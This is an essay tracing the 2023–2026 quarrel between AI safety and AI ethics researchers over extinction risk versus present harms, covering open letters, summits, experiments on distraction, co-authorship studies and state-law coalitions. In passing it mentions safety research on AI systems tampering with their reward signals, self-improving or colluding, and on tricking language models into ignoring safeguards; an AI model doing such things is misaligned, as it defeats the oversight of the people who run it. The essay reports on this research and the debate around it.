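In 2016 sceptics could describe the warnings as the opinions of celebrities and philosophers, although Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, had also given them. This became much harder in May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that his intervention conjured up science fiction blockbusters, and advised readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to the problems of today. In June Meredith Whittaker,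 a co-founder of AI Now, spoke of "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and Deborah Raji spoke of a "sci-fi narrative" that distracted people from problems they could start working on.

On 30 May Hinton and Bengio, along with Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, as it is for pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that it is crucial to address the harm AI is already doing, but the statement does not mention this harm.

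The organisers kept the statement brief because, as they wrote in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks". In 2010 Nils Nilsson had described colleagues who avoided work on advanced AI for fear of losing their respectability. A list of famous computer scientists was a good way to reduce that fear. It was boundary work in reverse, since the signatories used their standing to bring a subject into serious science.

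The critics had to change their arguments. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects some of the replies. In 2017 Ryan Calo had pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Bostrom had no formal training in AI. Now he argued that if AI threatened humanity, it would do so by worsening inequality, degrading information and using up natural resources. The computer scientist Mark Riedl thought a focus on extinction implied that other harms did not matter, and noted that research funding is limited. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics and regulation, called the statement an attempt to interfere with the European Union's AI Act.

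AI researchers including Nuria Oliver and Bernhard Schölkopf also made the distraction argument that June in The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks rather than speculating about its potential*, where they called superintelligence even more speculative than general AI. The signatures had shown that concern about extinction was respectable among experts, but not that most of them shared it.

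A year later the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* quoted the bioethicist Nancy Jecker's complaint that people who work in technology "lack formal training in ethics" and so should not lead public debates about it. Calo had made the opposite objection to doomsayers, that they knew too little about computers. Jecker and her colleagues also combined two forms of the distraction argument that opposing sides had made in 2016. They held that catastrophic scenarios drew attention from discrimination, as Crawford had said, and from AI's benefits, as the think tank ITIF had said.

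### *Nature* and the frozen O-rings

At the end of June the editors of *Nature*, which had published Crawford and Calo's article seven years earlier, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes their contrast between "fearmongering narratives" and serious discussion of actual risks. The editors compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand and thought it helped technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

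Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought the editors had forgotten an elementary rule of safety, that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can ignore it. He illustrated this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after a cold night had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned about the seals, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

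Seven people died on *Challenger*, and Price suggested that a technology that might kill everyone should meet a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he put at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Anyone who sets aside the risk of extinction must therefore be extremely confident, and Price did not believe a journal's editors could be when leading scientists in the field disagreed with them.

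One objection is that the rule would forbid almost anything, since people can imagine a catastrophe following from any new technology. Price answered that the probabilities experts gave for an AI disaster were far from tiny. He had to rely on their judgement, and the surveys behind such numbers have the weaknesses that Dietterich and others complained about. But the rule's threshold is one in ten million, so the risk might still exceed it even if the experts were exaggerating a thousandfold.

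The rule is a persuasive argument against dismissing the risk altogether, but it is less useful for answering the editors' practical complaint. A hospital or ministry that accepts Price's reasoning still has to decide how to divide its time between extinction and a faulty benefits program. Price wanted a community that dealt with both, and said that focusing on only one would be like tying a hand behind one's back.

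### Whose interests

Many critics in 2023 went further than Crawford had in 2016 and argued that extinction talk helped the companies causing present harms. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) explains how it might do so. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that the product is extremely powerful, which attracts investors and staff. The company can also ask for rules that only large firms can afford to follow. While its executives are talking to legislators about extinction, they do not have to answer questions about copyright or low pay.

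This is plausible, but some companies preferred the opposite argument. No leader of Meta had signed the statement on extinction when its organisers announced it. In November Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said it was important not to let "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" crowd out nearer problems. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called debating extinction "an absurd use of our time". Meta let outsiders download its language models, and licensing rules inspired by fear of extinction could have made that difficult. Either argument could apparently serve a company's interests, depending on what it sold, just as Giannandrea and Socher had once found it useful to talk about bias.

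*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the causal claims in this argument separately. Critics say that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, but a simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry. More hype also need not mean less attention to present harms, since companies have reason to care about harms that damage their brands. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation may well distract from present harms, but they can do so without mentioning extinction, as companies were already doing in the ethics debates that Ochigame and Metzinger described.

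### An ideology with seven names

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the trouble went back further than any company's interests. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to improve human beings through technology. *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) traced these movements to twentieth-century eugenicists, who also wanted to perfect humanity. Gebru and Torres saw both the wish to build general AI and the fear that it will kill everyone as products of this tradition.

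Unlike simpler versions of the distraction argument, this explains why people who feared general AI kept founding companies to build it. It also has some historical support, since Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. But an argument can be right even if it comes from a disreputable movement. Hinton and Bengio also became publicly worried only after language models improved faster than they had expected, so membership of a movement poorly explains their views.

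Critics of Gebru and Torres objected that the acronym combines ideas that people hold separately. Bristow and colleagues, who took no position on the ideology, suggested distinguishing the general idea of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. Someone can want reliable machines without wanting to fill the galaxy with digital people. Bristow and colleagues also noted that even Gebru and Torres were unsure how many AI developers held these beliefs.

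In *The TESCREAL bundle*, Gebru and Torres urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can test whether such a system is safe, but nobody can specify an adequate test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. This recommendation does not depend on the paper's historical argument, and a safety researcher who wanted to stop the race towards general AI could accept it entirely.

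### Was there a schism?

In July 2023 Emily Bender objected to journalists calling the quarrel a "schism". Her essay *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* argues that a schism requires a group that was once united. In her view, scholars had spent years documenting what automated systems did to people, and those who feared rogue AI had neither belonged to that group nor built on its work. Sætra and Danaher quote her description of them as powerful "johnny-come-latelys" who were not "natural allies" of people working on real harms. Bristow and colleagues quote another line from her, in which she explained that elites worried about extinction because they were unlikely to suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". Crawford had made the same point when she wrote about fears of an AI apex predator.

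Bender was right that the fairness workshops and the institutes that studied existential risk had developed separately. Her remark about latecomers is fair to Hinton and most of the executives, but not to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who were writing about superintelligence by the early 2000s, more than a decade before the fairness workshops began. The two groups can still have much in common despite their separate origins.

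In a version of their paper revised in September 2024, Bristow and colleagues describe the AI safety and AI ethics camps as stereotypes and list questions on which people within each camp disagree, such as whether open models are dangerous and whether AI will soon do most economically useful work. Most people in both camps think that companies neglect their responsibilities, and they support many of the same rules. But the paper also finds that people in AI safety generally expect someone will eventually build machines nobody can control, while people in AI ethics consider this unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. The camps also differ in their values. The safety side tends to count how many people a danger could affect, including people not yet born, whereas the ethics side gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

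Bristow and colleagues worried about what political scientists call sorting, in which people adopt all of their camp's opinions together. Sorting leaves fewer people with a mixture of views who can explain one side to the other. They therefore recommended that people speak up when they agree with their opponents. Brauner and Chan (2023) had done this in August in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing from the safety side that people should discuss present harms too. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals and thanked their helpers without naming them, which suggests that the dispute was heated.

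Sætra and Danaher suggested settling the matter as a company's board would. A chemical manufacturer may face both a spill next week and the long-term collapse of its business, and competent managers plan for both. They chart each risk by its likelihood and potential damage, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher tentatively classified discrimination as extremely likely and extinction as unlikely but far worse. People might even agree to acknowledge the risk of extinction and tolerate it for now.

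However, no one can fill in the chart without estimating how likely extinction is, which is the two sides' main disagreement. Sætra and Danaher also admitted that some people consider the estimating itself political, because choosing which risks to measure already favours certain interests. They thought a truce on particular measures, such as audits of algorithms, might be possible, though they did not expect Bender, Gebru or Torres to agree on a chart.

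### Two days at Bletchley Park

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It chose to focus on misuse of the most capable models and loss of control over them. Officials wrote that they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. Three of the four discussions about risks dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers, and the other covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality.

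Two days earlier, more than a hundred organisations and individuals had told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in a letter that the event was a missed opportunity. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports their complaint that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, quotes the letter's objection to "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by corporations that also wanted to shape the rules. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* names Mozilla and the AI Now Institute among the supporters.

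The distraction argument is stronger here than almost anywhere else, because a summit has a fixed number of hours and seats. The government's defence of its choice of topics was reasonable, since extinction would affect every country, whereas each parliament can legislate on its own country's benefits software. But this does not explain why trade unions and civil rights groups had so few seats, when they would have had useful views on who should supervise powerful companies, whatever the danger under discussion.

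Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, tried to broaden the subject in a speech in London on the first day of the summit. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man when a faulty algorithm cost him his health insurance, or for a family when biased facial recognition sent a young father to prison (Harris 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". This was shrewd politics, since it let the critics use the summit's most impressive word for the harms that concerned them. It also made the word less precise, because losing one's insurance is terrible in a different way from the end of humanity.

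The Future of Life Institute had made a similar move the week before, when it and Encode Justice, an organisation of young campaigners, published a letter proposing three US policies to address both present and future harms.

In early 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, though it could not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports this conclusion and argues that neither side of the debate had thought enough about what AI was doing outside the rich world. According to the paper, disinformation in Kenya had been a serious problem even before large language models.

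### What 10,800 people thought after reading the headlines

Despite the argument about distraction, hardly anyone had tested whether it happened. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

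Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. If the distraction argument is right about individuals, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. These are the differences in their ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | First study (3,000 people) | Second study (3,000) | Third study (4,800) |
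|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, from 1 to 10 | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened, from 1 to 10 | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. Testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant, and it goes against the distraction argument, because reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm as well. The drop of 0.42 is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold, with a corrected P value of 0.051. The third study did not reproduce the drop, although it was not an exact repeat of the second, in which half of the participants were British.

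The article's title therefore slightly overstates the result. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write, accurately, that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction. They also found that both the control group and the readers thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. When the University of Zurich announced the result, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

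Hoes was less careful on social media, where she wrote that people prioritised current threats "over sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post from the safety side, calls the phrase obnoxious but fairly concludes from it that any bias she had was not in favour of people who worry about extinction, so there is less reason to suspect her of wanting this result.

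A more important limitation of the experiments is that participants don't have to choose between risks and can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten. The distraction argument is mainly about newspapers and parliaments, which do have to choose. Reading five headlines in one sitting may also have less effect than years of coverage.

Other research suggests that warnings about extinction do not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that campaigns about existential risk had not led to sustained public action. People became more concerned when they read about jobs, relationships or mental health. This should reassure critics who feared that Terminator scenarios would crowd out other concerns, and it gives safety campaigners a self-interested reason to talk about present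 harms.

### Grants, bills and searches in 2023

Data on institutions from the year of the quarrel are rougher, but they concern money and laws rather than opinions. The Ford Foundation, a major funder of AI ethics, gave larger grants after the statement on extinction than before it:

| Recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
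| Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |

On the day of Harris's speech, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms and related aims. These donors had evidently not abandoned AI ethics for superintelligence. But grants take months to arrange, and interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT's release, so AI ethics might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

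Policymakers also continued to address AI's immediate harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of advanced models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. However, introducing a bill takes little effort, and most bills never become law.

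Google searches for leading AI ethics researchers and organisations followed a similar pattern, mostly holding steady or rising during and after the spring of 2023. A simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, controlling for general interest in AI, linked growing interest in existential risk to slightly more searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League and slightly fewer for copyright. It showed no clear effect for most topics. The model assumes that nothing else made searches for these topics rise and fall together, which is unlikely. The quarrel itself may have made its participants better known, and people who looked up Bender after a row on Twitter did not necessarily learn anything about biased hiring software.

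Distraction is most likely among legislators and public funders, but none of this evidence measures how legislators spent their time or which research proposals funders turned down. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced models, which became its AI Safety Institute that November, and it is unclear what the Treasury would otherwise have done with the money. Bristow and colleagues also report the complaint that the safety community recruited students and placed sympathetic people in influential positions more effectively than its critics did. Surveys of newspaper readers cannot detect such an effect.

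*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the question contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Their claim is about institutions, so it is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results.

Some critics have since made a version of the distraction argument that does not assume concern for one danger reduces concern for another, so it could apply even to a legislator who worries equally about bias and extinction. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously and object to extreme optimism as much as to extreme pessimism. They think both weaken AI governance by directing it towards abstractions such as superintelligence when it should be holding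 people accountable for the systems they build and use.

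## Division and coalitions, 2024 to 2026

Most descriptions of the 2023 quarrel came from open letters, interviews and social media arguments, where the most combative people on each side look typical. Researchers have since tried to measure the division by examining who writes papers together and what those papers are about. They found a separation, although the most striking figure is hard to interpret.

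### Who writes with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with AI safety or AI ethics. It mapped these papers as a network, linking any two people who had written a paper together and leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Of the links, 83.1 per cent joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers, a share known as the network's homophily. If two groups of equal size chose their co-authors at random, it would be about half.

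Roytburg and Miller labeled papers "safety" or "ethics" by keyword, using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and called a paper "pure" if it matched terms from only one list. The lists are a rough guide. "Testing", "validation" and "explainability" are on the safety list, while "copyright", "deepfakes" and "transparency" are on the ethics list. A fairness paper that mentions validation therefore counts as mixed, and a paper on helping an image classifier cope with unfamiliar pictures counts as safety even if its authors never considered superintelligence.

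In a trial on 225 papers with known subjects, the keywords found 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but also picked up many irrelevant ones. Roytburg and Miller therefore used a language model to remove the irrelevant papers, and its decisions matched those of human readers more than 90 per cent of the time. This improved the selection of papers, but the labels still depended on the keywords.

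By this method, 51 per cent of the authors in the network are mixed. Half of the regular contributors may work on both subjects, or people who write more papers may simply be more likely to use a word from the other list in at least one of them. Among all authors, most of whom have a single paper in the collection, 18 per cent are mixed.

It is unclear how Roytburg and Miller treated mixed authors when they calculated homophily. They report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent. Those two figures give exactly 83.1 per cent overall if the network contains only two groups, with no mixed group. But by their own definition, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed.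 Roytburg and Miller may have assigned mixed authors to whichever side they leaned towards, but the paper does not say so. Although the separation is too large to be chance, it does not support their claim that four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the fields is fragile, because 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections. Their detailed results, however, are about authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Scientific networks usually depend on a few prolific people, and this one would do so even without the dispute over science fiction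 scenarios.

Their results also complicate the picture of two closed camps, because the safety side is fairly tightly knit while the ethics side is scattered. Only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers can reach each other within five links, against 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers. For pairs with one researcher from each side, the figure is 16.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are assigned at random.

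Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact, since people can read and use each other's work without collaborating. A single figure for all six years can't show whether the division grew after 2023.

### What they write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the subjects of papers rather than people. The 1,770 ethics papers in their sample are the full proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. No conference is devoted solely to AI safety, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the websites of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers.

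Some problems belonged almost entirely to one side. Only the ethics papers paid much attention to software that manages workers, to people who cannot appeal against an automated decision, or to the unequal effects of AI's environmental costs. Only the safety papers dealt much with machines that tamper with their own reward signals, improve themselves or collude with one another. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found problems that both sides studied for different reasons:

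| Shared problem | Main interest in ethics papers | Main interest in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a model does | useful explanations for the people affected | understanding, monitoring and controlling the model |
| Unreliable benchmarks | fair outcomes | robustness, misuse and uncontrolled capabilities |
| Weak governance | liability and accountability | technical reliability from design to use |
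| Unknown training data | sources, copyright and abusive content | what the model memorises and how it generalises |
| Data that change over time | whether decisions stay fair | whether performance gets worse |

Both also studied malicious use, such as tricking a language model into ignoring its safeguards, although the ethics papers came to it later.

People who agree that opaque models are a problem may still need different solutions. Someone refused a loan needs an explanation they can use in an appeal. A safety researcher wants to check a model for deception, and may be satisfied with a diagram that only a specialist can read. A company could pay for the kind of explanation the researcher wants without ever providing one that a loan applicant can use.

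Over the years the average safety paper has become more like the average ethics paper, but ethics papers have not moved toward safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be part of the reason, since they make everyone's prose more alike. Their way of collecting papers also assumes the division they set out to study. They count everything presented at AIES as ethics, although that conference has included work on advanced AI since its first meeting. One of the two researchers categorized all 3,550 papers from their titles and abstracts alone.

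They describe four ways in which people deal with the division:

- **Radical confrontation** means trying to discredit the other side. It can expose hidden assumptions, but it also drives away newcomers and people with mixed views.
- **Disengagement** means refusing to discuss the disagreement, often by insisting that one only does technical work.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence** means sharing a conference or a committee while each side keeps to its own subject.
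- **Critical bridging** means stating the disagreements openly and working together where that is still possible, for example on tests that both sides have designed.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, and they intend their list of shared problems to help with it. They acknowledge that confrontation may be more useful where a compromise would only make a company look responsible. They also leave out funding, lobbying and the social differences between the two communities, though they think these may be the main causes of the confrontation. Gebru's complaint about effective altruism was largely about funding.

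### An association for safe and ethical AI

The clearest attempt to bring the two communities together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), led by Stuart Russell. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a summit of governments there. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at the second conference a year later. They welcomed the association but noted that its call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

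Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 for a study published in August 2026, recruiting most of them through that second conference. They mainly wanted to know why so few people who study harm from AI do research with human participants, but some of the answers are directly relevant to the division.

The survey asked participants to rate four possible harms, including biased decisions and human extinction. They rated both among the higher risks and considered biased decisions more imminent. Researchers with technical backgrounds and those who study AI's social effects largely agreed about how serious the harms were. This agreement is surprising after the arguments of 2023, when each side accused the other of ignoring the real danger. But a conference with both "safe" and "ethical" in its name attracts people who are willing to take both seriously, and those who regard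 talk of extinction as marketing had little reason to go.

The participants disagreed more about methods. Technical researchers valued studies with human participants less than social researchers did, and they collaborated least with people from other disciplines. Cost may explain some of this. After losing a grant, one interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 experiment on how people work with AI, while another said a purely computational paper cost less than $1,000. A researcher in a theoretical group avoided human studies because colleagues might think she was there only to do "'woman' research", a form of boundary work unrelated to science fiction.

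Some interviewees thought IASEAI still leaned towards the safety side. One said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". These are individual impressions, but they match critics' complaint about the Bletchley Park summit.

### The fight over state laws

Political cooperation did not require the two communities to write papers together or like each other, but it was difficult because they often used the same words for different things. By June 2024, "AI safety" had become like "election integrity", which everyone supports but defines differently, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024).

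In 2024, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety formed an alliance with the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, which focuses on economic inequality, to sponsor California's SB 1047. The bill would have required companies to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting in part that it covered models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. AI ethics researchers had long called for attention to how institutions use AI, and Newsom gave this concern as a reason to reject a safety bill.

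A much larger coalition formed in May 2025, when Republicans in the House of Representatives added a provision to a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. Colorado had already passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, and legislators in California and New York were working on rules for the most powerful models. The provision threatened all of them, so people who disagreed about which mattered most had the same reason to oppose it.

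Well over a hundred organisations signed *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to congressional leaders. They included Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, Data & Society, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which had asked the White House in 2016 to act on discrimination. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, also signed, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on issues including the risks of advanced AI. Other signatories included organisations of nurses, teachers, musicians and environmentalists.

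The signatories described biased health-care decisions, chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, and sexual deepfakes of women and girls. They added that unregulated AI might help someone attack critical infrastructure or produce biological weapons. They did not mention superintelligence or extinction. They said they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the bill but were united against this one.

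This is very close to what Stix and Maas proposed in 2021, that people agree on what to do even if their reasons differ. Agreement was also easy in this case, because the signatories only had to agree that states should remain free to pass laws and could still want different ones. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's terms, this was coexistence and not yet bridging.

Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Center for AI Safety signed that letter, though the institute joined a similar appeal to the Senate in June. Another letter, with 77 signatories, came from campaigners for children's safety. Common Sense Media (2025) organised it with Encode and two other groups. On the right, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis attacked the ban as a "clear giveaway to tech giants" (Axios, 2025), which put Bannon on the same side as the Distributed AI Research Institute, though the two did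 not have to sign the same text.

Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, tried to save it through a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. PBS reported that the new version was designed to protect child safety laws and a Tennessee law against imitating artists' voices with AI. Child-safety campaigners and musicians' organisations still opposed it, and signed the June appeal to the Senate in response. The signatories objected that states would have to show that their laws put no undue burden on AI systems, which would be hard for any law written specifically to restrain AI. Blackburn then withdrew her support. Cruz blamed "outside interests" and listed China, Newsom and a teachers' union leader among the opponents.

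On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, on an amendment that Blackburn sponsored with Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, credits an "ideologically diverse coalition" that included 40 state attorneys general, 260 state legislators and faith leaders. The margin exaggerates the agreement, since even Cruz voted for removal after his compromise failed. It is doubtful that AI researchers of either kind changed the outcome, since Republican senators probably cared more about children, country musicians and states' rights than about risk scores or runaway AI.

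The coalition held together after its victory. In November 2025 more than 250 organisations opposed an attempt to put a similar ban into a defence spending bill (Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025), and Congress left the ban out. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and singling out Colorado's law on discrimination. More than 130 groups later opposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Demand Progress says would also stop states from regulating AI. Its sponsors are a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, so both sides of the argument now include Republicans and Democrats.

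### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this would be safe and controllable, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The public would also have to support its development. In 2023 the institute had proposed a six-month pause, but this prohibition had no end date.

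More than 700 people had signed the statement when the institute published it, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Hinton, Prince Harry and the businessman Richard Branson. Gizmodo also listed Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former Obama and Biden administration official Susan Rice, the former UN human rights commissioner Mary Robinson, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI.

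The statement gave these people several reasons to sign, listing economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and civil liberties, human dignity and national security before extinction. Journalists were most interested in extinction. Fortune's headline for the report by O'Brien (2025), *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, described the signatories as wanting a ban before superintelligence "destroys the world".

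The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the one-sentence statement in 2023 that called the danger of extinction important. They did not sign this one, which would have stopped work that their companies were doing.

Some AI ethics researchers had a different reason not to join the call to prohibit superintelligence. In *The AI Con*, published in May 2025, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argued that people who promise superintelligence and people who fear it spread the same hype. Hanna works at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which had just signed the letter opposing a ban on state laws. Signing that letter was consistent with this view, because it did not require believing that superintelligence is possible. A call to prohibit superintelligence treats it as something companies might build, so joining the call would help spread what these researchers consider hype.

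The two campaigns therefore attracted different coalitions. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Michel Justen, who works for a centre that trains journalists to cover AI, introduces newcomers to the factions by pointing out that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Justen discloses that the main donor to AI safety, now called Coefficient Giving, funds the centre, which links the guide to one of the factions it describes.

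### Proposals to slow down in 2026

The next large appeal came from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worried about AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, the first step in I. J. Good's account of an intelligence explosion.

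Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. His November plan would require companies to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It would also require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the laboratories. Amodei opposed a general pause, so the plan falls well short of what the Future of Life Institute wanted.

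AI ethics researchers had demanded outside scrutiny since 2017, when AI Now told public bodies to stop using systems that nobody could audit. The inspectors in Amodei's plan would check whether a model was dangerous. A hospital or a welfare office could still use an approved model badly, so anyone who also wants inspections of how models are used has to ask for them separately.

*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), describes how candidates of both parties in the November 2026 midterm elections campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Energy use had been one of the subjects that ethics guidelines most often neglected. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, by Transformer (November 2026), campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly,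 but AI seems to have decided few races. Neither community had built its agenda around electricity prices, but both may benefit from voters' concern about them.

### Who still says "science fiction"

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier divided the people arguing about AI into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The doomsayers feared extinction, the reformers wanted to stop present harms, and the warriors spoke of national security and competition with China. Schneier wrote that the doomsayers' fears sounded like science fiction, "but these people are serious". He sided mostly with the reformers and warned against letting "Hollywood nightmare scenarios" distract from their concerns. But the warriors did the most to change official policy in the years that followed, and they had little regard for either of the other groups.

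The change was obvious at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He objected that worrying about the dangers would slow the United States down, not that they were fictional, and this objection applies equally to audits for discrimination and research on loss of control.

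About 60 countries signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the declaration did not sufficiently address national security and global governance. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it had neglected the risks of advanced AI. Trade unions and civil rights groups had also called the Bletchley Park summit a missed opportunity, because they thought it had focused on those risks at the expense of other issues. By the later summit, the American government had turned away from both agendas.

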